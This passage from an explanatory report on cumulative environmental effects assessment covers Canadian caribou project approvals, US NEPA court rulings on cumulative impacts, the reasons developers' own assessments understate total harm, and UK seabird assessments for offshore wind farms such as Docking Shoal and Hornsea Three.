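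The lack of reasons goes back to the original Act. In 1992, opposition members of Parliament called the power to justify harm an "immense loophole" and tried to limit it to projects that contribute to sustainable development. The government defeated the amendment, arguing that politicians should answer to voters for these decisions and that a stricter test would give judges too large a role. But voters need to know the reasons to hold politicians to account, so Olszynski's complaint is strong even if one accepts the government's argument.

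### What an approval rate leaves out

Approval rates could in principle be high because assessment works well. If assessment led developers to drop their worst projects and fix the others before officials decided, officials would approve nearly everything left.

Collard and colleagues found 114 assessments but removed 49 because the developer had withdrawn, the assessment was unfinished, or the documents mentioned caribou without discussing potential harm to them. Leaving out withdrawals makes sense in a study of what officials decide, but it understates how often assessment stops a project. If assessment had stopped all 49 projects, the approval rate would fall from 98% to 56%. That is an extreme assumption, since many of the 49 were not withdrawals and developers also withdraw for other reasons, such as lack of money. The Yukon sample has the same problem, because some of the 43 projects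 that Cameron and Doyle removed from their initial 135 were withdrawals.

A lack of money can also stop a project after approval. Yukon's government approved the Mactung mine in 2014, but the company went bankrupt the next year and never built it.

There is good evidence that some developers changed their plans. After the refusal of Kemess North, a different company proposed an underground mine nearby. According to the Government of British Columbia, the new design put the waste in an old mine pit instead of Amazay Lake and replaced a planned road corridor with a tunnel. The environment minister announced in the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Kemess Underground Project* (2017) that this version was unlikely to cause significant harm and could go ahead. Counting only the decisions would give one refusal and one approval, and leave out the fact that the lake survived. The new mine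 isn't operating, and the company paused construction in 2020, according to AuRico Metals' *2023 Kemess Annual IAAC Report* (2024).

No new version of New Prosperity has followed, although the Government of Canada (2014) invited another proposal when it announced the refusal. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Teẑtan Biny Gagaghut'i (Teẑtan Biny Agreement)* (2025), mining there now requires the consent of the Tŝilhqot'in Nation, whose territory includes the lake.

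The benefit of other changes is harder to judge. In 2016 Nunavut's review board recommended that the Back River gold mine "not proceed at this time", as Nunatsiaq News' *Nunavut board says no to western Kitikmeot gold mine* reported. The company returned with a 72-page plan to mitigate, manage and monitor its effects on wildlife, including three caribou herds, according to ArcticToday's *Caribou again dominate Western Nunavut gold mine project review*. The board's recommendation changed what the company promised, but it is uncertain whether the promises would help the caribou, because so little is known about how well mitigation works.

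Of the two Yukon developers who withdrew after the board recommended rejection, one immediately reapplied without the access road and got approval. The other reapplied in November 2025, and the board was still reviewing that application when Cameron and Doyle published their report. The first case looks like a small success for assessment, because the developer gave up a road that could have brought more hunters and predators into caribou habitat.

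But projects can also grow after approval. At a Yukon property called 3 Aces, the first approval in 2011 allowed 5 kilometres of new road. In 2015 the company was allowed to build 15 kilometres, partly because a river separated the new roads from a public one and would discourage hunters from using them. It then got approval for a bridge over the river and, in 2016, for another 30 kilometres of road.

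## What courts ordered and what followed

Americans who think an agency has ignored cumulative effects can sue. Since NEPA gives them no general right to sue, they usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a federal court set aside an "arbitrary" or "capricious" decision. Because NEPA is procedural, the judge rules only on whether the agency studied the project properly. In a lawsuit, unlike in the reviews of documents, the agency can defend its analysis against an opponent with a stake in the result.

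### How the duty became enforceable

Judges began to require cumulative analysis three years before the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations did. Schultz identifies *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Callaway* (1975) as the first such case to reach a federal appeals court. The Army Corps of Engineers had studied a plan to dump waste off the Connecticut coast without considering other parties' proposals to dump at or near the same site. The court required the Corps to consider all the dumping together.

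In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Sierra Club wanted the Department of the Interior to write one impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court did not require one, because nobody had formally proposed a regional coal programme. It held that agencies had to write a joint statement only when several related proposals for a region were pending at once, and that agencies had wide discretion over how to define the region. Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, objected that Congress had meant NEPA to inform agencies while they were still developing their proposals.

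The court noted that the Sierra Club could instead have challenged the statements for individual coal projects. A group that wants a regional study therefore usually has to sue over the documents for a single mine or timber sale.

In *Fritiofson v. Alexander* (1985), another appeals court extended the analysis of single projects further into the future. The Corps had assessed a permit to fill part of a wetland on Galveston Island, Texas. The loss at that site was minor, but more building was likely across the island. The court ruled that the Corps had to consider foreseeable development even if nobody had formally proposed it, and listed five things that a cumulative analysis must identify:

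1. the area where people or wildlife will feel the project's effects;
2. the effects expected there from the project;
3. other past, proposed and reasonably foreseeable actions affecting the same area;
4. the effects of those other actions;
5. the overall effect if all of these accumulate.

Some agencies tried to postpone assessing cumulative effects. In a 1990 case about logging in Alaska's Tongass National Forest, the Forest Service argued first that it had covered cumulative effects in its 1979 forest plan, and then that it would cover them in the next one. The court rejected both arguments. Schultz reports that several scholars call this practice a "shell game", because an agency can refer readers of a project document to the plan and readers of the plan to the project documents.

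### How often agencies lost

*Cumulative Impact Assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act* (Smith 2006) examined 25 opinions on cumulative effects from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Challengers won 60% of the cases over ten years, and eight of the latest 11. Agencies lost mainly because they had written no cumulative analysis, omitted obvious projects, or asserted without evidence that there would be no cumulative effects, and Smith concluded that the judges were not demanding perfection. McCold and Holman had found the same faults in environmental assessments from 1992.

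Schultz reviewed all 22 published appellate rulings from 1998 to 2009 on the Forest Service's cumulative analyses. The service lost 13 of 19 cases in the Ninth Circuit and won all three in the Tenth, which covers Colorado, Utah and neighbouring states. It lost most often because it had not adequately analysed other relevant projects. The two reviews overlap in years and cases, so Schultz's result does not independently confirm Smith's.

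The Forest Service planned a timber sale on Cuddy Mountain in Idaho and three more in the same roadless area. It acknowledged "some risk" that the remaining old forest would be too small for the species that depend on it, but did not estimate how much old forest the other three sales would remove or whether they would affect the same pileated woodpeckers. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the service needed quantified or detailed information and could not wait to collect it through monitoring after the logging.

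The Tenth Circuit was more trusting of the Forest Service. In 2006 it considered a new categorical exclusion that let the service approve salvage logging on up to 250 acres without an environmental assessment. The service had based the limit on the average size of past projects. The median was only 50 acres, but a few very large projects, including one of 9,000 acres, had raised the average. The judges deferred to the service's statistics. They also assumed that its staff would notice if many small projects were adding up to serious harm, although staff do not write a cumulative analysis for excluded projects. Three rulings are too few to measure how much the courts differed, but Schultz's account of their reasoning suggests that they did differ.

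### Why litigated cases are not typical

Few NEPA decisions reach a court. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) studied 1,499 NEPA lawsuits of all kinds filed between 2001 and 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged one decision in 450. About 95% of all NEPA decisions were categorical exclusions, most of them routine. Courts ruled on full impact statements more often. Rulings on the adequacy of final statements equalled 16.1% of the number of statements issued, and from 2005 to 2013 rulings against agencies equalled 6.9%.

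The litigation rate for environmental assessments is much less certain because nobody keeps a central count of them. Ruple and Race estimate that agencies write about 2,560 a year. If assessments made up the same share of all lawsuits as they did of rulings on the merits, opponents challenged roughly one in 80. With the Council's 1990s figure of 45,000 a year, the rate would be closer to one in 1,500.

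Agencies usually win NEPA cases. Ruple and Race found that the government won 63.3% and lost 18.6%, with the rest ending neutrally. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, of which agencies won about 80%. Agencies' record on cumulative effects in the Ninth Circuit is much worse, but it can't be fairly compared with these figures. Ruple and Race counted jurisdictional dismissals as government wins, even though the judge hadn't considered the agency's analysis. Smith and Schultz looked at opinions that dealt with cumulative effects, nearly all from one court.

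Plaintiffs also choose their cases. Ruple and Race argue that environmental groups have limited money and are reluctant to spend it on weak claims. A group with several complaints about a timber sale is most likely to stress cumulative effects when the analysis is missing or obviously poor. The 60% loss rate is therefore a poor guide to how many cumulative analyses are unlawful.

The low rate of lawsuits also does not mean that the unchallenged analyses are sound. A small project that adds slightly to an existing burden may attract no opponent with the money to sue. The court record is best read as evidence of what went wrong in the challenged documents.

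### What happened after agencies lost

A court that finds a violation can send the decision back to the agency for correction (remand). It can also cancel the approval (vacatur) or stop the work (injunction). According to the Congressional Research Service, vacatur is the "ordinary" remedy, but judges often weigh the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption vacatur would cause. This weighing favours projects that are already well advanced.

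No one appears to have systematically counted what happened to projects after agencies lost in court over cumulative effects. Smith, Schultz, and Ruple and Race counted rulings, not what agencies did next. Individual projects can show what is possible after a loss, but not how often.

The Forest Service recently lost a court case on cumulative effects over its Twisp forest project in Washington State. In 2020 the agency proposed thinning and burning across 77,037 acres to make the forest less vulnerable to severe wildfire. A fire in 2021 burned part of the area, and the agency cut the project to 24,140 acres. It turned most of the remainder, including a large area that had not burned, into a separate proposal called Midnight. The final Twisp assessment did not consider the combined effects of the two projects.

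In *North Cascades Conservation Council v. United States Forest Service* (2025), Judge Gould of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the service should have included the Midnight project in its cumulative effects assessment. The service relied on a 2006 case in which the court had excused it for omitting a timber sale still at an early planning stage. But it knew much more about Midnight, because it had already analysed treatments for the whole area in its draft, and an official had written that Midnight would probably go ahead. The court ordered a remand so that the service could correct the assessment and decide whether it needed a full impact statement. Citing an earlier opinion, Gould noted that new analysis might lead to different conclusions.

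The earlier victory established that the Forest Service had to study the Twisp and Midnight projects together, but so far it has not stopped either of them. The service went on to approve Midnight, and conservation groups sued in August 2026 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Massive Washington Logging Project That Would Harm Old-Growth Forests*, 2026). On 1 December two groups brought a new lawsuit over Twisp, which Headwaters Wire's *Conservation groups sue over logging projects in Washington, Montana national forests* (2026) still describes as covering about 24,140 acres. The plaintiffs allege that the service broke its commitments to protect owls and streams as logging moved forward (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Washington Logging Project Threatening Old-Growth, Northern Spotted Owls*, 2026).

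Agencies also renewed approvals after remands on other grounds. In 2021 a federal court invalidated the review of Willow, a large oil project in Alaska, partly over greenhouse gases. The Bureau of Land Management wrote a supplemental impact statement and approved the project again. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit found that the bureau had not properly explained why the version it approved departed from the bureau's own standard for choosing among alternatives, but the court left the approval in place.

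In a similar case, an appeals court in 2021 found fault with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's review of two gas export terminals near Brownsville, Texas. It let the approvals stand because it expected the commission to fix the problems and feared that canceling them would endanger the financing. The commission approved the terminals again. In 2025 the court found more errors and again declined to cancel the approvals, as Danko, Hernandez and Wagner report in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*.

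The Forest Service updated its assessment for the 9,500-acre Round Star project in Montana in response to a court order about endangered species, according to *Flathead Forest updates Round Star Project following court order* (Smalley, 2026).

Some court losses do stop a project. In October 2026 the Bureau of Land Management dropped its appeal of a ruling that had halted its Blue and Gold logging plan in Oregon, according to *BLM drops appeal of ruling that found logging project risked 'ecological disruption'* (Blow, 2026). The bureau could still propose a different plan for the same forest.

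In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), the broadest victory on cumulative effects, the Ninth Circuit blocked a Forest Service rule nationwide rather than a single project. The rule was a categorical exclusion for thinning projects of up to 1,000 acres and controlled burns of up to 4,500 acres, which together could affect more than a million acres a year. The Forest Service admitted that it had never assessed the cumulative effects of the whole category.

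In 2006 the Tenth Circuit accepted that many small excluded projects might together harm the environment, but said the Forest Service would catch such problems by checking for "extraordinary circumstances". Congress later created its own exclusions for some forest work, and in 2020 the same court ruled that the service could skip this check for one of them because the statute didn't require it. The service could therefore miss cumulative harm from projects under that exclusion, since they require neither an assessment nor the check that the court relied on in 2006.

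Lawsuits can also delay projects. The Breakthrough Institute found that an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of an assessment or impact statement and the end of the appeal. Not all of that time is delay, because an agency can often proceed during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop. The institute argues that NEPA lawsuits mostly cause delay, since agencies usually win. Delaying a project meant to reduce wildfire risk could itself harm the forest.

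The threat of a lawsuit may also lead agencies to write better documents. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent longer on their impact statements tended to face fewer lawsuits, but they had data for only a few agencies and the relationship was not statistically significant.

### Seven County and the repeal of the regulations

Four weeks after the Twisp ruling, the Supreme Court made NEPA cases harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had written an impact statement and technical reports totalling more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully assessed the additional drilling and refining that the railway might lead to. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed.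 It told judges to give agencies substantial deference and said that agencies do not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review.

A narrow reading of this is more convincing than a broad one, which could end cumulative analysis because other projects are always separate in some sense. The refineries were far from the railway, some of them in Louisiana, and would have had effects of their own there. In a cumulative analysis, the other projects affect the same fish or forest as the project under review, so the assessor needs to know about them to predict that project's effects.

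This argument is stronger for existing projects than for possible future ones. In a 2025 case about removing wild horses, plaintiffs argued that the Bureau of Land Management had ignored the effects of a possible increase in livestock grazing. The Tenth Circuit said that NEPA does not require an agency to evaluate the effects of a separate project, and gave "a possible future project" as an example.

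The Council on Environmental Quality has removed the regulations that defined cumulative impacts. The removal first took effect in April 2025. The Council told agencies to revise their own procedures, and several issued new ones that July. The law firm WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reports that the new procedures do not expressly require cumulative impact analysis.

The repeal does not necessarily end the duty. The court in *Callaway* derived it from NEPA itself, before the regulations existed. Even in *Kleppe*, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency might have to study related proposals together if they were pending at the same time. Congress still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Plaintiffs can therefore argue that the Council's regulations only restated an obligation already in the statute. But they now have to persuade judges who defer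 to the agency on how much to study to enforce a requirement that is not spelled out.

Agencies have done better since *Seven County*. The lists compiled by Danko and colleagues imply that agencies won outright in 11 of 19 appellate NEPA rulings earlier in 2025 and in 11 of 12 later that year, when the only exception was the mixed result on Willow. The numbers are small, and different kinds of case reached the courts in the two periods. In one of the later rulings, in October 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the Forest Service's analysis of cumulative effects from cutting burned trees (ELR, *American Whitewater v. United States Forest Service*, 2025).

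Twisp was one of two appellate losses on cumulative effects in 2025, both decided before *Seven County*. In the other, the Tenth Circuit faulted the Forest Service for opening land in Colorado to domestic sheep without considering the danger to neighbouring herds of wild bighorn sheep, which can catch a deadly disease from domestic sheep. The service had mentioned those herds in its assessment. The court had trusted the service in earlier cases but objected to this obvious omission.

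WilmerHale, which advises developers on permits, examined 44 trial and appellate rulings that applied *Seven County* in the first year after it was decided. Agencies won more than 80% of them. The firm still considers cumulative impacts a weak point for agencies that skip the analysis or leave out obviously adjacent projects. Most of these cases involved decisions made under the old rules, so they are limited evidence of how judges will treat the new procedures.

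*Seven County* also reduces what plaintiffs gain by winning. The Supreme Court said that judges may have no reason to cancel an approval over a deficient analysis unless the agency might reject the project after further study. Plaintiffs will often struggle to show this, because an agency that loses in court can usually write a longer document and approve the project again.

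## Why a developer's own assessment understates the total

When a court orders a better cumulative analysis, the agency or developer that wrote the first one usually writes the next, with the same motives, information and powers. Critics of project-level assessment have identified several ways these lead to low estimates of the total harm. Their evidence, mostly Canadian case histories and professional experience, is good evidence that each problem occurs, but not of how much each one lowers the estimate.

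### What developers want and what they can find out

A developer takes part in an assessment to get a project approved. *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Noble, 2010) points out that cumulative effects assessment has a different purpose, which is to learn how a river or a herd responds to everything that affects it. The developer gains little from studying those responses in more depth than the regulator demands. The gap in quality between British assessments for large wind farms and for fish farms fits this explanation, since regulators usually ask for less detail on small projects.

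The cost of studying cumulative effects strengthens a developer's motive to understate them. Kennett (1999) notes in *Towards a New Paradigm for Cumulative Effects Management* that the first developer in an undeveloped region has to pay for surveys that competitors can later use in their own applications. The necessary study may also be out of proportion to the project. For example, a builder in British Columbia's Fraser Valley might need to know how much riverside habitat the entire valley has lost to put a new housing estate in context.

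Developers consistently have reason to play down their own contribution and how much it matters, but they don't always want a low total. On damaged land, they can gain by stressing how much others have already destroyed, as assessors did in a dozen of the caribou cases that Collard and colleagues reviewed.

Even a conscientious developer may be unable to find out what its neighbours intend, because their plans can be confidential. The developer of the Cheviot mine had no formal way to get this information and, according to Noble, had to rely on the goodwill of other companies. The panel that reviewed the mine had trouble dealing with the effects of nearby logging. Environmental groups sued, and a federal court overturned the authorisation and sent the project back for further work on cumulative effects. Kennett thinks the panel's poor treatment of logging contributed to the court's decision.

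An assessor who can't get a neighbour's plans will usually leave them out. This biases the total downwards because it has the same effect as assuming the neighbour will do nothing.

Government data can also come too late. In the Northwest Territories, a regional baseline study had not yet produced useful information by the time the diamond-staking rush was over and the assessment of the first major mine was complete.

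### How fifteen small losses add up to 46%

Assessors measure a project's added effect against a baseline condition. They often take this baseline from recent fieldwork, so the damage from each approved project becomes part of the next project's baseline.

Suppose a caribou herd has 10,000 hectares of habitat, and a regulator treats the loss of less than 5% of the remaining habitat as insignificant. Fifteen developers apply one after another, and each removes 4% of what is left at the time. After all fifteen projects, 0.96^15 of the original habitat remains, which is about 54%, or 5,400 hectares.

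| Project | Habitat before (hectares) | Habitat removed (hectares) | Loss the developer reports | Total loss from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 2nd | 9,600 | 384 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 5th | 8,493 | 340 | 4% | 18.5% |
| 6th | 8,154 | 326 | 4% | 21.7% |
| 15th | 5,647 | 226 | 4% | 45.8% |

Every developer passes the test, and 46% of the original habitat is gone.

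A stricter test for each project would slow the cumulative loss but set no limit on it. The developers of Terra Nova, an oil field off Newfoundland, counted an effect as significant if it affected 1% of a population, 1% of the environment's carrying capacity, or valued or endangered species. Kennett reports that the review panel called these definitions "blunt instruments" that did not properly account for cumulative impacts. About 70 successive losses of just under 1% would still halve a population that did not recover between them.

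A fixed baseline would not help by itself. The fifteenth developer removes 4% of the remaining habitat but only 2.3% of the original, so measuring that project alone against the original makes it look even smaller. The assessor also has to add up every loss since the baseline date and compare the sum with a limit on total loss.

If that limit were 5% of the original habitat, the second developer would exceed it. Suppose the government instead chooses 20%, the threshold the Jackpine panel used. The first five developers together take 18.5%, and the sixth would bring the total to 21.7%. The regulator would have to refuse the last ten projects, unless one of those developers could fit a smaller project into the remaining 154 hectares.

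The ten refused developers were turned down because they applied later, although each wanted to clear less land than any of the five who got approval. A government could avoid this by giving all fifteen an equal share of 133 hectares, or by choosing the most valuable projects, but it would have to reserve the capacity before the first developer applied. Three Canadian specialists, Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker, acknowledge that their own reform proposals don't settle what to do about later projects once earlier ones have used up the capacity.

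The example counts every hectare equally, which can understate the harm. *Perspectives from landscape ecology can improve environmental impact assessment* (2021) describes how a small project can cut the link between two large patches of habitat and do far more damage than its area suggests. The example also leaves out regrowth, which would reduce the loss.

Assessors can often reconstruct an older baseline cheaply. Canada's national archive holds more than six million aerial photographs, some from the 1920s. The same paper compares a 1937 photograph of the Lakelse River in British Columbia with one taken after a forestry road was built without proper drainage. The road appears to have trapped water and created a large wetland. A biologist who saw only the present site could easily record the wetland as its natural condition. Someone still has to choose the baseline year, and old photographs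 don't show how much of the earlier landscape people want back.

Measuring from the present is appropriate for learning what one project adds, because the assessor should compare the future with the project to the future without it, and both start from today. It is a mistake to treat the result as a measure of the total effect.

Canadian law on consulting Indigenous peoples makes a similar distinction. The Kenney Dam in British Columbia was built in the 1950s without consultation with the First Nations it affected. In a 2010 case about a new agreement to sell the dam's power, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the government's duty to consult covers the effects of its current decision, not earlier harm. Audino, Axmann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Forging a Clearer Path Forward for Assessing Cumulative Impacts* that past harm can still matter because it may make the new effect more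 serious and so require deeper consultation.

### Study areas and early screening

A developer can also make a loss look smaller by measuring it against more land. If the fifteen developers used a region of 100,000 hectares, ten times the size of the herd's habitat, the first project's share would fall from 4% to 0.4%. Even the combined loss of 4,579 hectares would be 4.6% of the region and pass the 5% test. The Yukon board's calculation for the Fyre Lake site worked the same way.

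A small study area understates the total by leaving out nearby disturbances. The 2021 landscape ecology paper tests this on three randomly chosen proposals in British Columbia's Skeena watershed. At one site, a 2.5-kilometre study radius would have included two logged blocks, while a 5-kilometre radius would have included five logged blocks and 19 contaminated sites. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so some increase was likely, but the smaller study would have missed all 19 contaminated sites.

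Developers in Canada often set the boundaries of their study areas themselves, subject to negotiation. A developer who wanted to make the harm look smaller could count other projects within a small area and calculate the percentage lost over a large one. Using the same area for both, based on a herd's range or a river's watershed, would be better.

Early screening, the shortcut that failed in the stream example, can keep assessors from combining the effects. Each of the fifteen assessors would stop after finding a 4% effect, and nobody would calculate the combined 46%.

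### Projects that nobody assesses

The total is also too low when some projects never get an assessment. Kennett accepts that governments have good reason to exempt small projects, because a full assessment is slow and expensive.

Alberta was approving thousands of oil and gas well sites a year in the late 1990s. Each new site in an undeveloped area needs a clearing and an access road, which can break up habitat and let in more people. Creasey, whose 1998 thesis Kennett recounts, found that the province excluded individual well sites from environmental assessment. With more applications and less money, the energy regulator had also sped up its approvals, so it could no longer screen effectively for cumulative effects, even in environmentally sensitive areas.

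Noble describes an area of southwest Saskatchewan with about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails in 1,940 square kilometres of prairie and sand dunes. Only five proposals there went through a full assessment. All five ended with a finding of no significant impact, and none of the assessors discussed cumulative effects. One proposal may cover several wells, so the share of wells assessed could be higher than five in 1,500.

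Exemptions can cover large projects too. In 2007 Saskatchewan's highways ministry got permission to add a second carriageway to about 110 kilometres of road without an assessment, provided it followed wetland protection guidelines. A later study by Nielsen found more than 120 wetlands wholly or partly inside the construction zone, and 458 within 500 metres of the highway at risk of losing some of their ecological function.

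Projects that are assessed may receive only a brief assessment. About 99% of Canadian federal assessments at the time were "screenings", the most basic kind. In 2009 the federal government also exempted many publicly funded roads, buildings and water systems from assessment, possibly as many as 2,000 projects over two years.

### What no developer can control

By the time the fifteenth developer applies, the other fourteen have removed 4,353 hectares. The fifteenth can give up its own 226 hectares but cannot restore the rest, so it has less reason to estimate the total carefully.

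The regulator's options are not much better, because the agency reviewing a new application usually has no power over a project that already has a licence, even when that project is causing most of the damage. Cleaning up an old plant and letting a cleaner one open nearby might do more good, but the agency can't arrange that through a review of the new plant.

Some solutions also work only before development starts. A government can designate shared corridors for roads and pipelines in an untouched area, but once each company has built its own, officials can only close roads or restrict hunting and fishing. Kennett also warns that developers may race to get approval before the total reaches a critical level. A limit on the total could make that race worse if the government allocates the remaining capacity to whoever applies first.

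### Which faults better practice could cure

Kennett treats most of these problems, including the shortage of baseline data, as structural. That seems too broad, because a government could address several of them while still assessing projects one at a time. It could collect regional data, require companies to disclose their plans, insist on ecologically sensible study areas, and stop assessors from dropping small effects before adding them up. It could also hire the assessors itself and bill the developers, which would weaken the developers' influence over the findings. In one case study in the 1999 practitioners' guide that Hegmann led, the work was easier because government agencies had obtained the industry data.

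But a correctable fault may still last for decades. *The challenges and opportunities in cumulative effects assessment* reports that defining the baseline, scale and significance of effects remained major challenges 45 years after Congress enacted NEPA.

Other faults are inherent in reviewing projects one at a time. Any such system needs a cutoff below which projects are too small to review, and the harm from those projects can add up. Disclosure rules cannot reveal projects that nobody has thought of yet. Reviewing an application lets officials decide that application, but not how much habitat the region should keep.

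Whether a region can accept losing half of its grizzly bear habitat is a political decision. Kennett argues that it depends on how many bears live elsewhere and how much people value them, and a mining company is badly placed to decide that for the public. Yet under the 1999 guide, assessors who had no official threshold were to suggest one, consult others, or leave the judgement to the reviewing authority. The guide also acknowledged that project reviews usually cannot deal adequately with regional "nibbling", in which many small projects wear away a landscape.

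### What project-level assessment does well

Project-level assessment is still useful. Kennett considers it well suited to gathering information about a project, improving its design, and checking that it will meet environmental standards. A survey crew on the site may find a spawning bed or calving ground that a regional planner working from satellite images would miss.

Project-level assessment can also catch large single contributors. If the first developer in the worked example had wanted 1,000 hectares, its project would have failed the 5% test immediately. The Kemess North panel objected to a company's proposal to fill a lake with mine waste without needing a regional plan. Where one or two very large projects cause most of the harm, individual reviews may address most of it.

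A project review is often the only official process in which people can raise concerns about cumulative effects. In the 1990s, Alberta let its land-use planning programme decline because of budget cuts and political resistance, and people took their concerns about the region to project reviews instead. Two decades later, Audino and colleagues, who work for the energy company Enbridge and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, found that project reviews were still a central forum for Indigenous groups' concerns about cumulative impacts. They wrote that these reviews generally lack the tools to resolve such concerns, and that developers are also frustrated because it is unclear which responsibilities are theirs and which are the government's.

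If a project review leaves out cumulative effects and the government hasn't considered them elsewhere, no one considers them before the project goes ahead. Developers can fairly complain about paying for a public debate over a region's future. In 1996 the president of the Mining Association of Canada wrote to the federal minister responsible for a proposed diamond mine, urging the government to deal with "only the project at hand". This would be a good argument if the government had already held the wider debate elsewhere.

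Sinclair and colleagues therefore want assessments at every level, from regional plans to single projects, to cover cumulative effects and use findings from the other levels. Duinker's support for this is notable because he and Greig had condemned Canadian practice a decade earlier. Noble also thinks developers should still have to consider how their projects fit into the wider region, even though they can't do the full analysis themselves.

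### When the sum is too high

Adding up project assessments can also overstate the harm. An assessor who is unsure of an effect may report the worst case, which is a reasonable precaution for one project. Suppose each of the fifteen developers expects to remove 4% of the remaining habitat but reports 6% to be safe. Combining their reports gives a loss of 60% instead of 46%. If their uncertainties are unrelated, it is very unlikely that all fifteen projects will remove 6%, although they might if every assessor used the same faulty model.

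The total may also include projects that never go ahead, such as Yukon's Mactung mine. Both kinds of error matter in predictions of seabird deaths at British offshore wind farms. A regulator who relies on an inflated total may refuse a project that the birds could have withstood. Each assessor therefore needs to report the most likely effect and a range around it, so that whoever adds up the projects can work out a realistic total.

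## Seabirds and offshore wind farms in the United Kingdom

Before British officials approve an offshore wind farm, they estimate how many birds from each protected seabird colony it and neighbouring wind farms will kill. If they cannot rule out serious harm to a colony, they have to refuse the project or justify an exception. Few other regulators have both a numerical estimate of cumulative effects and a rule that limits what they can approve based on it, so this is a favourable setting for project-level assessment.

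### The "in-combination" test

The rule comes from European Union habitats law, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. The law protects particular sites, including Special Protection Areas for birds, such as a cliff where kittiwakes (a small gull) nest. If a project is likely to have a significant effect on a site, alone or "in combination" with other plans and projects, the authority deciding whether to approve it must make an "appropriate assessment". It can approve the project only if it is sure, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that the project will not harm the site's integrity.

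An authority that cannot reach that conclusion may still use an exception called a derogation. The Marine Directorate's *Scottish Ministers’ Consideration of the Case for a Derogation* (2025), written for the Berwick Bank wind farm, sets out three conditions that ministers consider in order. There must be no alternative solution, and there must be "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". Ministers must then secure compensation that protects the national network of sites as a whole, so one colony may shrink if others gain enough.

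Officials have to judge how far a colony can shrink before the loss harms the site's integrity, because the law sets no maximum number of bird deaths.

### From bird surveys to a total

The calculation starts with surveys of how many birds use the proposed site. Suppose that kittiwakes would fly through the circles swept by the blades 50,000 times a year if they ignored the turbines, and that a blade would hit the bird on 10% of those flights. That gives 5,000 deaths a year. Most birds avoid the blades, so modellers multiply this figure by the share that do not. The estimate is 50 deaths a year if 99% avoid them and 100 if 98% do.

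Other birds die because they avoid the wind farm and lose a feeding area. If 5,000 guillemots use the site, and 60% leave and 3% of those die as a result, the estimate is 90 deaths. If 30% leave and 1% of those die, the estimate is 15. Researchers can count the birds that leave, but finding out how many die as a result is much harder.

Assessors then divide the deaths among colonies and add the deaths caused by other wind farms. Suppose 25 of the 50 kittiwakes come from a protected colony of 20,000 adults, and other wind farms kill 75 more from it each year. The new project alone kills 0.125% of the colony each year, and all the farms together kill 0.5%.

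Finally, modellers project the colony's size with and without the wind farms and divide the first result by the second. In a simple model, if the farms remove a fraction *h* of the colony each year for *T* years, the ratio is (1 − *h*)^*T*. Over 35 years, the ratio is 0.957 for the new project alone, meaning the colony is about 4% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and 0.839 for all the farms together, or about 16% smaller. Full models also include the birds' ages, breeding success and chance variation.

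The ratio is useful because modellers can estimate it without knowing whether the colony will grow or decline for other reasons. It can mislead for the same reason, since a colony 16% smaller than it might have been could be thriving or close to disappearing.

### The refusal of Docking Shoal

On the same day in July 2012, the government approved two wind farms off Norfolk, Race Bank and Dudgeon, and refused a third, Docking Shoal, because of the potential harm to Sandwich terns, which nest at Blakeney Point and Scolt Head Island. The energy department's announcement, *New offshore wind farms will bring huge boost to UK capacity* (DECC, 2012), quotes the energy minister, Charles Hendry, as saying that "it would not be appropriate to consent all three applications".

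Centrica had worked on the Docking Shoal offshore wind farm for eight years when the project was refused planning consent. Broadbent and Nixon's *Refusal of planning consent for the Docking Shoal offshore wind farm* (2019) examines the decision from the perspectives of the developer, the regulator and an official adviser. It concludes that the refusal centred on both the project's own effects on seabirds and the possible cumulative effects of neighbouring farms. It also describes how the regulator moved towards counting all foreseeable neighbouring projects.

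The cumulative total helped change this decision, but the government had an unusual advantage because it could consider all three applications together and choose among them.

### Hornsea Three and the kittiwake towers

Hornsea Three is a large wind farm that the Danish company Ørsted is developing in the North Sea. The planning inspectorate reported on it in July 2019, but the government repeatedly postponed its decision while it gathered more evidence about birds, according to New Power's *Orsted wins consent for Hornsea Three offshore wind farm*. On 31 December 2020, the government accepted that the project would harm kittiwakes from the Flamborough and Filey Coast in Yorkshire, but gave consent on grounds of overriding public interest and required compensation for the harm.

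Ørsted's main compensation for the kittiwakes is a set of artificial nesting structures, each with room for about 500 breeding pairs. The structures are meant to give kittiwakes that lack good nesting places somewhere to breed, so that they raise enough young to replace the birds the turbines kill. This works only if a shortage of nesting space is limiting the population, and more ledges will do little if the birds are short of food.

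Ørsted built the first structures in spring 2023. Ørsted (2024) reported that one chick had hatched in the first official breeding season and said a colony can take several years to establish itself, so it is too early to judge success or failure from this result. The consent order requires three structures to be available for three full breeding seasons before any turbine operates, a condition that can be met even if no birds nest on the ledges. However, the order also requires success criteria, monitoring and further measures if the first ones are inadequate.

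A critic quoted in Riviera's *Hornsea Project Three offshore windfarm finally secures consent* called the scheme "unproven" and warned that it might take a decade or more to learn whether it had worked. Hornsea Three and many other wind farms would already be built by then.

### Berwick Bank

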